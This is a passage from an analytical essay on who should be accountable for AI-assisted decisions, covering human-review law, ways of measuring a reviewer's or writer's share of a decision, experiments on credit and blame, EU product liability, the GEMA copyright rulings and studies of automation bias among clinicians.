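The laws in the table determine which protections people get or what a firm must provide, not whether a reviewer who passes one of these tests is responsible for a bad decision. Similarly, LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which London's local government technology office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in British data protection law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must carry it out to comply with the law.

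A reviewer who passes the test can make a wrong decision without being to blame. A hiring manager might study every application carefully and still reject the best candidate because of a forged document that nobody could have spotted. A reviewer who fails the test can still deserve blame. The manager who glanced at the red candidates had the training and the authority, and she had their answers in front of her. The ICO calls her rejections solely automated so that the candidates get their safeguards, and the legal finding that no human was meaningfully involved should not excuse her.

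There is still a good argument for using these tests to assign accountability. They list things a reviewer needs before it is fair to blame her, and the firm controls most of them. An investigator could first ask whether the firm gave her suitable training, the relevant information, real authority and enough time (which the laws neglect). If it didn't, the firm should answer for the bad decision. If it did, the investigator could ask whether she used them as carefully as a competent colleague would have. A court hearing a negligence claim can consider the same circumstances, but it usually starts with the person the patient or client has sued. Starting with the firm would be fairer to the reviewer, and the firm is more likely to have the records.

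Firms may hire reviewers only to satisfy the test. A British employer that can show meaningful human involvement doesn't have to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, and a Californian business that does so is exempt from the automated-decision rules altogether. Either could give a reviewer a training certificate and an override button, then set a quota that leaves her no time to apply the training or use the button. A careless regulator would accept the firm's paperwork. If the same test also determined blame, the firm could use that paperwork to argue that she was at fault.

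One remedy would be to give people an explanation whenever an AI's output strongly influences a decision about them, whether or not a human reviewed it. Metikoš favours this for the GDPR, and the Austrian data protection authority took a similar approach in 2020. Requiring an explanation would remove one reason to hire a token reviewer. It should add only modest work for firms whose reviewers do their job properly, since a reviewer who has really judged a case already knows her reasons.

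Regulators could also require firms to prove how much time their reviewers had. Before relying on a reviewer's signature, a firm that gives her 400 cases a day should have to show how she could judge each one.

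## Whether the human share can be measured, and the case for holding firms responsible instead

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to say how much of a decision was hers. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that nobody can determine the human share of work done with some newer AI systems that carry out long tasks and adapt to their users along the way. One example is a "deep research" agent, which searches the web, chooses its own sources and writes a report on the user's subject.

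Suppose a legal scholar has used such an agent for months. She has often asked about comparative constitutional law, so the agent starts including foreign cases she did not request. She finds them interesting and asks for more, and one of them leads to the best argument in her report. The agent found that case, but it was extrapolating from her habits, which had changed in response to the agent. Mukherjee and Chang call such contributions "unmappable". In their view, even a perfect log of who typed what would not show whose idea it was.

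Mukherjee and Chang don't think all generative AI has this problem. When someone writes prompts for an ordinary image generator and picks among the results, the human and AI roles stay distinct, which is why the U.S. Copyright Office could divide *Zarya of the Dawn* into parts. The scholar's report can't be divided this way. They also reject a separate rule for entangled works. Somebody would first have to decide which works were entangled, and similar collaborations would be treated differently depending on how easy they were to trace.

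### Rights to the person, harms to the firm

Their remedy is "functional equivalence", meaning that when reasonable record-keeping can't separate the human and AI contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent and allocate rights and responsibility on other grounds. In copyright, courts would presume that the person or organisation that orchestrated the work owns it. To benefit from this presumption, the applicant would have to identify who directed the work, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final version. In patent law, the inventors would be the people who directed the research, verified the result and put it into practice, even if the AI supplied the crucial insight.

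In dangerous or high-impact fields, Mukherjee and Chang suggest strict liability for developers, who would have to pay for harm without anyone proving that they were careless. Firms that deploy AI would face wider enterprise liability, which also doesn't depend on finding an individual at fault. For common but less serious harms, a no-fault fund could compensate people, as an American scheme does for vaccine injuries. Firms could reduce their liability by showing that they had followed best practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. Users would still be responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

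An engineer who used an agent to design a footbridge might own the drawings, while the agent's developer might have to pay if the bridge collapsed. This approach deliberately separates credit from liability, giving rights to whoever organised the work, to encourage useful work, and liability to whoever was best placed to control the risk beforehand, to prevent harm. A demanding authorship test could then deny someone a copyright, and an injured person would still have someone to sue.

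The proposal applies only if the human and AI contributions remain inseparable after reasonable record-keeping, so a court would still have to decide whether they can be separated, which is the decision Mukherjee and Chang wanted to avoid. This problem matters less for harms, because a strictly liable developer pays either way.

### Measuring a reviewer's share

Engineers have tried to measure what Mukherjee and Chang consider unmappable. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If a lender is equally likely to approve or refuse a loan, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. The human share is the uncertainty that remains once the AI's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

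human share = H(outcome | AI's output) ÷ H(outcome)

The reasoning is that if the AI's output doesn't settle the outcome, the human must have settled the rest.

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all loan applications, and a reviewer overturns 5% of the recommended approvals and 5% of the recommended refusals. Half of all applicants still get a loan, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the AI's recommendation can predict the outcome with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits, so the reviewer's share is 0.29.

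Here is how other reviewers would score with the same AI. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in every row.

| What the reviewer does | Uncertainty left once the AI's recommendation is known | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from the AI in 5% of cases | 0.29 bits | 0.29 |
| Ignores the AI and flips a coin | 1 bit | 1 |
| Checks every file and rightly agrees each time | 0 bits | 0 |
| Accepts every recommendation unread | 0 bits | 0 |
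| Reverses every recommendation | 0 bits | 0 |

The coin-flipper gets full marks without exercising any judgement. The careful reviewer would have stopped a bad loan if the AI had recommended one, but she gets the same score as the reviewer who reads nothing, because the formula counts only the loan outcomes and her checking changed none of them.

Her share also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it makes mistakes in 5% of cases, evenly in both directions, and she corrects them all, her share is 0.29. If the vendor then reduces the error rate to 1%, her share falls to 0.08, even though she reads every file as carefully as before.

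Douer and Meyer claim that their model measures only causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on outcomes, and they treat the duties that come with a role separately. They worry mainly that people may face legal liability for outcomes they barely influenced. They applied the model to a weapon system in which an AI and an operator each try to tell targets from things that resemble them. If both use the same values for right and wrong decisions, and the AI is more than twice as sensitive to the difference between targets and lookalikes, the operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20%, even though the operator always makes the final decision. The calculation assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the AI is.

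This supports Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's point that people can be "in the loop" but control very little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a later experiment in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with both people's measured responsibility and how responsible they felt. But a low share of responsibility can't by itself excuse a reviewer, because reviewers can lower their share by skipping the checks.

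The 2018 formula averages over many decisions, but an investigator usually has to judge one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents three measures for use after the event, two of which apply to a single past interaction.

Their 2018 paper describes an older method that also works for single decisions. It counts how many things would have to change before a person's choice made the difference, and if the count is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). When a committee of five votes unanimously, two other members would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each member scores 1/3. A loan reviewer with the final say is always decisive and scores 1. The careful reviewer who agreed with the AI therefore has full responsibility under this method and none under the entropy formula. Her colleague who read nothing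 gets the same two scores, so neither method distinguishes between them.

### Measuring the human share of a text

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) use similar mathematics to estimate how much of an AI-assisted text comes from its human user. They calculate how unpredictable the text is to a language model, first without the user's prompt and then with it. If the prompt reduces the unpredictability from 100 units to 40, they put the user's contribution at 60%.

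The researchers tested the measure on abstracts, news articles, patents and poems. They gave the AI either a complete human text to polish or only a summary, a title or a subject, though they did not use the subject-only version for poems. Scores fell as people supplied less. Human judges also compared pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, and they agreed with the measure's ranking in 95.93% of comparisons. In two examples from real chatbot conversations, a request to edit or rewrite a text scored 92.86%, while a request for help with creative writing scored 16.14%.

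However, the measure is easy to fool. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked AI models to write news articles from titles and to include eight random codes such as PX-7A9-A11. Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so the user gets a lot of credit for it. With one model, the codes added 20 points to the human score, while supplying a summary of the article instead of just its title added only 17. With another model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when the researchers hid the codes from it.

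Xie and colleagues had cautioned that they were measuring information, not creativity or authorship, and a code can be valuable information in a laboratory protocol. A deeper problem, which arises even when nobody cheats, is that a transcript does not show who wrote the prompt. Suppose a user's contribution would be 80% if she wrote the prompt herself and zero if she pasted it from another chatbot. An evaluator who sees only the transcript has to give the same estimate in both cases, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. Amin and colleagues point out that a better language model can't solve this, because the transcript lacks the necessary evidence about how the person worked.

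Counting words can also understate a person's contribution. *NIRVANA* (2026), which presents a dataset of students' essays written with ChatGPT, calculates the proportion of the final words that each student added. The paper acknowledges that this can overlook a student who writes an entire essay, asks ChatGPT to proofread it and pastes the corrected version over the original. Her score could be close to zero although all the ideas are hers.

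Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, try to measure the ideas instead. For example, a scientist might find four flaws in a paper and have an AI turn her notes into a full peer review. The flaws are still her findings, even though the AI wrote most of the words. The paper's method extracts the claims from a document and has an AI rebuild the document from fewer and fewer of them. The score rises with the number of claims it must remove before the rebuilt document is no more surprising than what an AI would write from the task description alone. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays, the method distinguished texts built on human ideas from those an AI had produced from a generic request. Paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back made little difference.

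That is closer to what an investigator needs, because a police report's claims matter more than its prose. But a person who checks the AI's claims and rightly keeps them all would get no more credit than the careful loan reviewer, because she adds nothing surprising. An invented flaw might also score as highly as a real one, because the method measures whether a claim is surprising, not whether it is true.

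Mukherjee and Chang are therefore right that nobody has a reliable way to divide a decision between a person and an AI, but that doesn't mean the person can't be accountable. If two movers drop a piano, its owner can complain to both without knowing how much of the weight each was carrying. Similarly, a reviewer who had the time and authority to stop a bad decision can answer for approving it, whatever her share. The difficulty of measurement is therefore not enough to justify holding firms responsible instead.

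### The gap and the crumple zone

One argument for holding firms responsible is that sometimes nobody else can fairly be held responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harms caused by machines that learn. The manufacturer may be unable to foresee what the machine will learn to do, and the user may be unable to control it, so neither meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

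Mukherjee and Chang describe a version of this problem within companies. An AI that screens job applicants might become biased as it adapts, even though no manager wanted the bias and no employee caused it. Employers are normally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but an AI is not an employee. The company could keep the savings from using the AI while rejected candidates had no claim against it. American discrimination law already closes part of this gap, because employers can be liable for biased selection tools even if a vendor built them. Legislators can close other gaps by deciding in advance who pays, much as financial regulators hold firms responsible for their systems. Such rules compensate victims without establishing that anyone deserves blame.

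The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a moral crumple zone. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver did not intervene. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, federal investigators named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks. A prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, leaving the driver to face the legal consequences.

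The crash is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone because watching the road was the driver's job. The driver was held responsible, but the bigger problem was that the company faced no criminal liability for its part. An official with forty seconds to approve each recommendation is a better example, since she may be doing her job as well as anyone could.

### Who can prevent errors most cheaply

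Another argument for holding firms responsible rests on cost rather than blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a lender's AI often misreads handwritten payslips. If 200 loan officers each handle 50 files a day and spend two minutes checking the payslip in each, the checks take more than 330 hours a day in total. The vendor might be able to fix the fault with a week of one engineer's time, and it has a good reason to fix it if it has to pay for the errors.

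Under the same principle, the individual is sometimes responsible. If an applicant's letter explains a gap in his employment, the officer reading it can easily prevent a mistake, while the vendor could not have known about the letter. It would also make sense to hold the lender liable rather than the vendor if the software works well but the lender uses it on documents it wasn't designed to read. Firm liability is easiest to justify for faults that recur across many cases, because an individual reviewer sees only a few of those cases and usually can't change the system.

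### What changes for software in Europe

European law is about to adopt a limited form of this approach. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it on a device or use it through the cloud. A company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. The product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as it can supply updates, which makes it harder for a company to treat an AI system as finished after selling it.

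The Directive came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after the 2026 deadline (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). A system that a hospital is already using by then will therefore generally stay under the 1985 rules.

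Under the Directive, people can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not trigger liability. A patient who received five times the right dose of chemotherapy because of defective software might have a claim. A borrower wrongly refused a loan, a family refused a council flat and the Maccabi supporters kept out of Villa Park would have no claim under it. Most office decisions that people now make with AI fall outside the Directive, although other laws may cover them.

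The exclusion of financial losses matters for AI agents that spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

The Directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. A dosing system is software, but its advice is information, so courts may have to decide whether the software or the advice caused an injury. The Directive mainly targets makers and suppliers of products. It gives a patient no new claim against a hospital whose software works properly but whose radiologists have no time to check it.

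The EU had considered a separate AI Liability Directive, but the proposal was withdrawn. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for new European rules. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules. A Green MEP mocked the idea that liability is bad for innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

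### Whether people would still check

If firms always paid, reviewers would have one less reason to be careful. This worry is strongest for self-employed reviewers. A doctor with her own practice might check an AI's recommendations less closely if the vendor had to compensate her patients for every error. Mukherjee and Chang would keep users liable for foreseeable misuse, but it is unclear whether accepting a recommendation without reading it would count as misuse.

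Employers often already pay the damages when their employees approve bad decisions. Employees check the AI's decisions because they could lose their jobs or licences. A firm that had to pay for every bad decision would have more reason to find out who was signing without reading, and to give its reviewers enough time. But it might do neither if paying occasional damages were cheaper. That may be tolerable when the damages fully compensate for a financial loss, but not when the AI's mistakes kill people.

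A discount for firms that follow best practice would encourage them to take care, but courts would have to examine how each firm behaved, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. An injured person might also receive less money because the firm that harmed her had good procedures, unless a no-fault fund made up the difference.

The firm can be liable while the reviewer is also accountable. The firm could compensate the victim, while the reviewer answered to her employer or licensing body for how well she had checked. Neither requires calculating her share of the decision.

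### What logs can recover

Better records might make some contributions traceable. Mukherjee and Chang are sceptical because a log can't capture where an idea came from, but an investigator often needs simpler facts. A saved Copilot search could have shown where the false West Ham match came from. A record of the loan reviewer's work could show whether she opened the applicant's file, for how long, and what she did when the AI made mistakes in similar cases. This record would be better evidence of her care than any of the scores, though an open file doesn't prove that she was reading it.

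Sharma and colleagues describe a more detailed method, developed by Kim and others, that breaks a task into separate requirements and uses the full conversation to attribute each one to the person or the AI. The method could work well for a report whose claims are easy to list, but less well for the legal scholar's argument, which grew out of months of mutual influence.

Mukherjee and Chang want researchers to collect logs on a large scale and use them to estimate human and AI contributions. They suggest using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose an AI working alone catches 90 of 100 fraudulent applications, a person alone catches 60, and together they catch 95. The person adds 60 if she comes first and 5 if she comes second, for an average of 32.5. The AI adds 90 if it comes first and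 35 if it comes second, for an average of 62.5, so the two shares add up to the 95 caught together.

Courts already accept statistical estimates when they calculate damages in competition cases, and Mukherjee and Chang hope courts could use estimates of the human share similarly. These estimates might help a vendor and a lender divide the cost of a thousand errors. They would be of little use in deciding whether the reviewer should have caught the fraud in a particular application, because they describe how the reviewer and the AI usually perform together.

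The firm will also usually be the one keeping the logs. In the experiment with random codes, someone who saw the full prompt would have reached almost the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only part of it. A firm facing a claim could similarly produce the records that make its reviewer look careless and withhold those showing her quota. Courts could discourage this by assuming that any missing records would have counted against the firm.

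## Whether credit and blame depend on the same things

An authorship test measures the kind of contribution that earns credit, so it can also serve as a test of accountability only if the same kind of contribution earns blame. Suppose complete logs show that a loan reviewer contributed almost nothing to a decision. She deserves little credit if the loan turns out well, but that doesn't mean she deserves little blame if it turns out badly.

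Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that credit and blame depend on different things. In their view, a person has to make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something to earn credit for a good result, but can earn blame for a bad one just by being careless. The credit–blame asymmetry is their claim that using AI lowers the credit a person earns for a good result, because the task takes less effort and skill, but not the blame for a bad one, because people can be as careless as before. In the central passage, which co-author John Danaher quotes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), they conclude that society might be justified in holding people accountable for careless errors in AI-generated text they use, however little skill went into generating it.

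Credit and blame can depend on different things even without AI. A best man who reads a speech a friend wrote gets little credit for the jokes. If the speech insults the bride and he never looked at it beforehand, he can't defend himself by saying he didn't write it.

The argument shows that a small contribution doesn't cancel blame. A small contribution may still reduce blame, since the friend who wrote the insult on purpose may deserve more blame than the best man who failed to notice it.

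### Robin's blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin either writes the post by hand using information from the internet, types short prompts into a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalised model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

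These are the differences from the version that Robin wrote by hand, in points.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −25 | −7 | +5 | +3 |
| United Kingdom | −19 | −4 | +11 | +13 |
| China | −12 | −7 | −3 | +2 |

Only the three drops in credit for the standard model and the two British increases in blame are statistically significant. The researchers had not predicted the British increases and could not explain them. For the standard model, after adjustment for the number of comparisons, the results are consistent with a true fall in blame of up to about 8 points in China and about 1 point in the United States.

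Singapore is missing from the table because the researchers excluded its control group. Because of a programming error, participants in that group saw information about language models before giving their ratings.

In every country and condition, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This is weak evidence for the asymmetry because participants rated credit and blame on separate scales, and 60 points of one may not equal 60 points of the other. They also gave more blame than credit when Robin used no AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons within each scale are more informative.

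Those comparisons have a weakness too. Robin skims the post in every version, but skimming a machine's text is more careless than skimming your own, because you already know what you wrote. Participants might have blamed Robin less for contributing less but more for taking a bigger risk, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Perhaps the second effect was stronger in Britain.

Robin earned nearly as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing the post by hand, although the personalised model took no more work than the standard one. Some participants explained that the output came from Robin's own earlier writing and ideas. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may therefore find it easier to claim authorship rights over what a personalised model produces. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably reject such a claim, because writing earlier posts doesn't determine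 the words of a new one. The public's idea of credit evidently differs from copyright law's idea of authorship, so experiments on credit test the authorship model only indirectly.

### When the result harms nobody

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people about someone who receives a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel, from either a human or an AI. As the help increased, participants regarded the writer as less of an author and less responsible, which seems to favour the authorship model.

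The results of the two experiments can both be right, because "responsible" probably meant different things to participants in each. Being responsible for a novel can mean having produced it, and a person who accepts help with a novel has done nothing careless, whereas Robin had published disinformation after barely looking at it. To test whether blame decreases as authorship does, the researchers would have needed a novel that did damage, for example by libelling a neighbour.

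Participants rated the writer the same whether the help came from a person or an AI, so the loss of credit may come from getting help of any kind. But they held an AI assistant less responsible than a human who gave the same help, and they didn't hold the writer more responsible as a result.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count emojis in five grids. Some of these workers could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always correct. Another 491 people in Britain could then spend their own money to destroy the workers' bonuses, with no financial benefit to themselves. Every worker they judged had a perfect score. They destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the AI, and 36% of the bonus of one who had used it for all five grids.

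Nobody had made a mistake or harmed anyone, so the participants were probably punishing what they saw as an unearned reward. This differs from holding someone accountable for a bad decision, but it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Denying that use may not help, since workers who reported never using the AI lost slightly more than workers whose record showed that they hadn't. A housing officer who expects her colleagues to think she is lazy for using AI may leave it out of the file, which would make it hard for an investigator to establish what she contributed.

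### Sharing blame with the machine

Participants in the blog experiment could blame only Robin. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a bad outcome and rated both an AI and its user, giving the AI 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. That experiment had no version without the AI, so it can't show whether the user would have received more blame if no AI had been involved. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants found fault with the user in every scenario of an AI behaving badly. Some thought the user should have switched to another model, and others criticised the prompts.

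Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About a third of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. The jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

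This complicates the asymmetry, because a user may get less of the blame if jurors are allowed to blame the AI too. But the shares, unlike Robin's rating, had to add up to 100%, so the user's share could fall even if no juror thought better of her conduct. The difference matters most to victims, since under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing.

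AI can also reduce blame by making a decision look more careful. For example, mock jurors judged doctors more favourably if the AI had agreed with them.

### Infringing without being an author

Copyright law itself uses different tests for credit and liability. A shop that sells pirated novels infringes copyright even though it wrote none of them, because infringement means using somebody else's protected expression without permission. If someone asks an image generator for a cartoon mouse and gets a near copy of a protected character, the prompt alone would not make them the author of the picture under the U.S. Copyright Office's test, but they could still infringe by publishing it. Closer copying of an existing work weakens the claim to authorship and strengthens the case for infringement.

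The human authorship threshold comes from a body of law that doesn't use it to decide who is accountable. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow it for that purpose.

Courts still have to decide whether the user or the provider of an AI is responsible for an infringing output. GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible, since the lyrics appeared only when somebody asked for them. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I, a higher court than the one that judged the three logos, rejected this argument and said that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025).

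Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces the court's reasoning that the prompts were simple and the models generated the specific content. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and operated them. The court held OpenAI liable for damages and left the amount for later proceedings. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

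Supporters of the contribution view can cite this ruling because the court asked who had determined the content, much as an authorship test would. But the court was judging OpenAI's own conduct. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it found that the lyrics were reproduced both inside the model and when ChatGPT delivered them to a user. A user who then posted the lyrics on a website would be committing a further act, which OpenAI's liability would not excuse.

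The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, the court also rejected Suno's argument that GEMA, which entered the prompts, was solely responsible because they were complex and deliberately aimed at infringement. A provider may therefore have trouble avoiding liability even when the prompts aren't simple. That judgment isn't final either, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out.

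The EU's highest court may soon adopt a test that depends less on contribution. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini reused its news articles in answers. The case concerns a special right of press publishers, not copyright in the articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that a chatbot's provider should be liable for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate measures against them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). A provider that neglects its safeguards would be liable for its carelessness, as Robin is to blame for skimming. The judges don't have to follow Szpunar's advice, and *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) takes the opposite view, that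 individual users are responsible for the output.

The example in the case also shows that infringement law can do little about errors. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. The pool was made up, like the West Ham match in the Birmingham report, but inventing a fact does not infringe a right that protects the way an article is written.

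### What a defender of the authorship model can still claim

If the asymmetry holds, failing an authorship test does not excuse someone from accountability. Passing might still be enough to make someone accountable, because a person who decided what a report would say would find it hard to justify refusing to explain it.

A defender could also reply that Robin decided to publish in every version of the story. On this reading, Robin lost credit for the writing, which the AI did, and kept the blame for publishing without checking, which Robin alone did. Credit and blame would then both depend on contribution, but to different acts. This could fit Cao's framework, which is based on whose reasons shaped the result. The reply is persuasive, but accepting it means giving up copyright's threshold, because deciding to publish a text doesn't make someone its author.

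Contribution may also affect how much blame someone deserves. If one officer invents a false statement and another carelessly repeats it, blaming them equally seems wrong, even though both should have to explain themselves.

A better experiment would vary contribution and care separately. Participants could read about a housing officer who refuses a family a flat. She either reaches her own conclusion before seeing the AI's recommendation or adopts the recommendation, and she spends either thirty minutes or thirty seconds on the file. The refusal turns out right or wrong. Participants would rate her on a single scale from blame to credit, and could also blame her manager and the software company without having to blame her less. The radiologist experiment came close to this design but did not separate contribution from care.

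If the asymmetry holds, reaching her own conclusion would earn the officer more credit for a right decision but no more blame for a wrong one, provided she took the same care. The authorship model predicts that it would increase both. If only the time she spent on the file mattered, credit and blame would both depend on care rather than authorship. None of these results would prove that people are right to assign blame as they do, but they would show whether a disciplinary panel that used an authorship test would be applying a standard the public recognises.

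## Whether reviewers can catch what an AI gets wrong

It is hard to justify blaming a reviewer for missing an error that almost any competent person in her position would also have missed. This is a problem for every view that holds a person accountable for a decision, whether because her judgement shaped it, because she holds the licence or because checking it was her job. A firm can at least pay for errors that nobody could have caught.

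Psychologists were studying this problem long before generative AI. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks resembling an airline pilot's. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without one missed 0.18. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none.

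The students with the aid followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. Across all 100 events, they still did better than the students without an aid, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An employer could therefore have good reason to install such an aid, even knowing that staff will miss many of the aid's mistakes.

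### Experts and beginners

The usual benchmark for professionals is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. These are the proportions of scans that the radiologists rated correctly.

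| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings to more than half of the 12 scans where the AI's suggestion was wrong. But nobody rated the scans without a suggestion, so some of those 12 may have been difficult anyway, and a hospital would probably soon stop using an AI that was wrong this often.

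In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI's false alarms swayed very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times.

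Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using and criticising language models diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%. Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice, so the gap was presumably larger in the other three.

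The findings are less bleak in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In many of the nine, paid online workers did tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. An experiment on tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also found a modest effect. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct their own mistakes.

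### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI may not have been misled by it. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. That looks like serious automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, classified any answer matching the AI's incorrect suggestion as biased, so all 93 diagnoses would count as biased under its definition.

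But in 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also got the diagnosis wrong without the AI. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. Over the whole trial, 477 readings changed from wrong to right.

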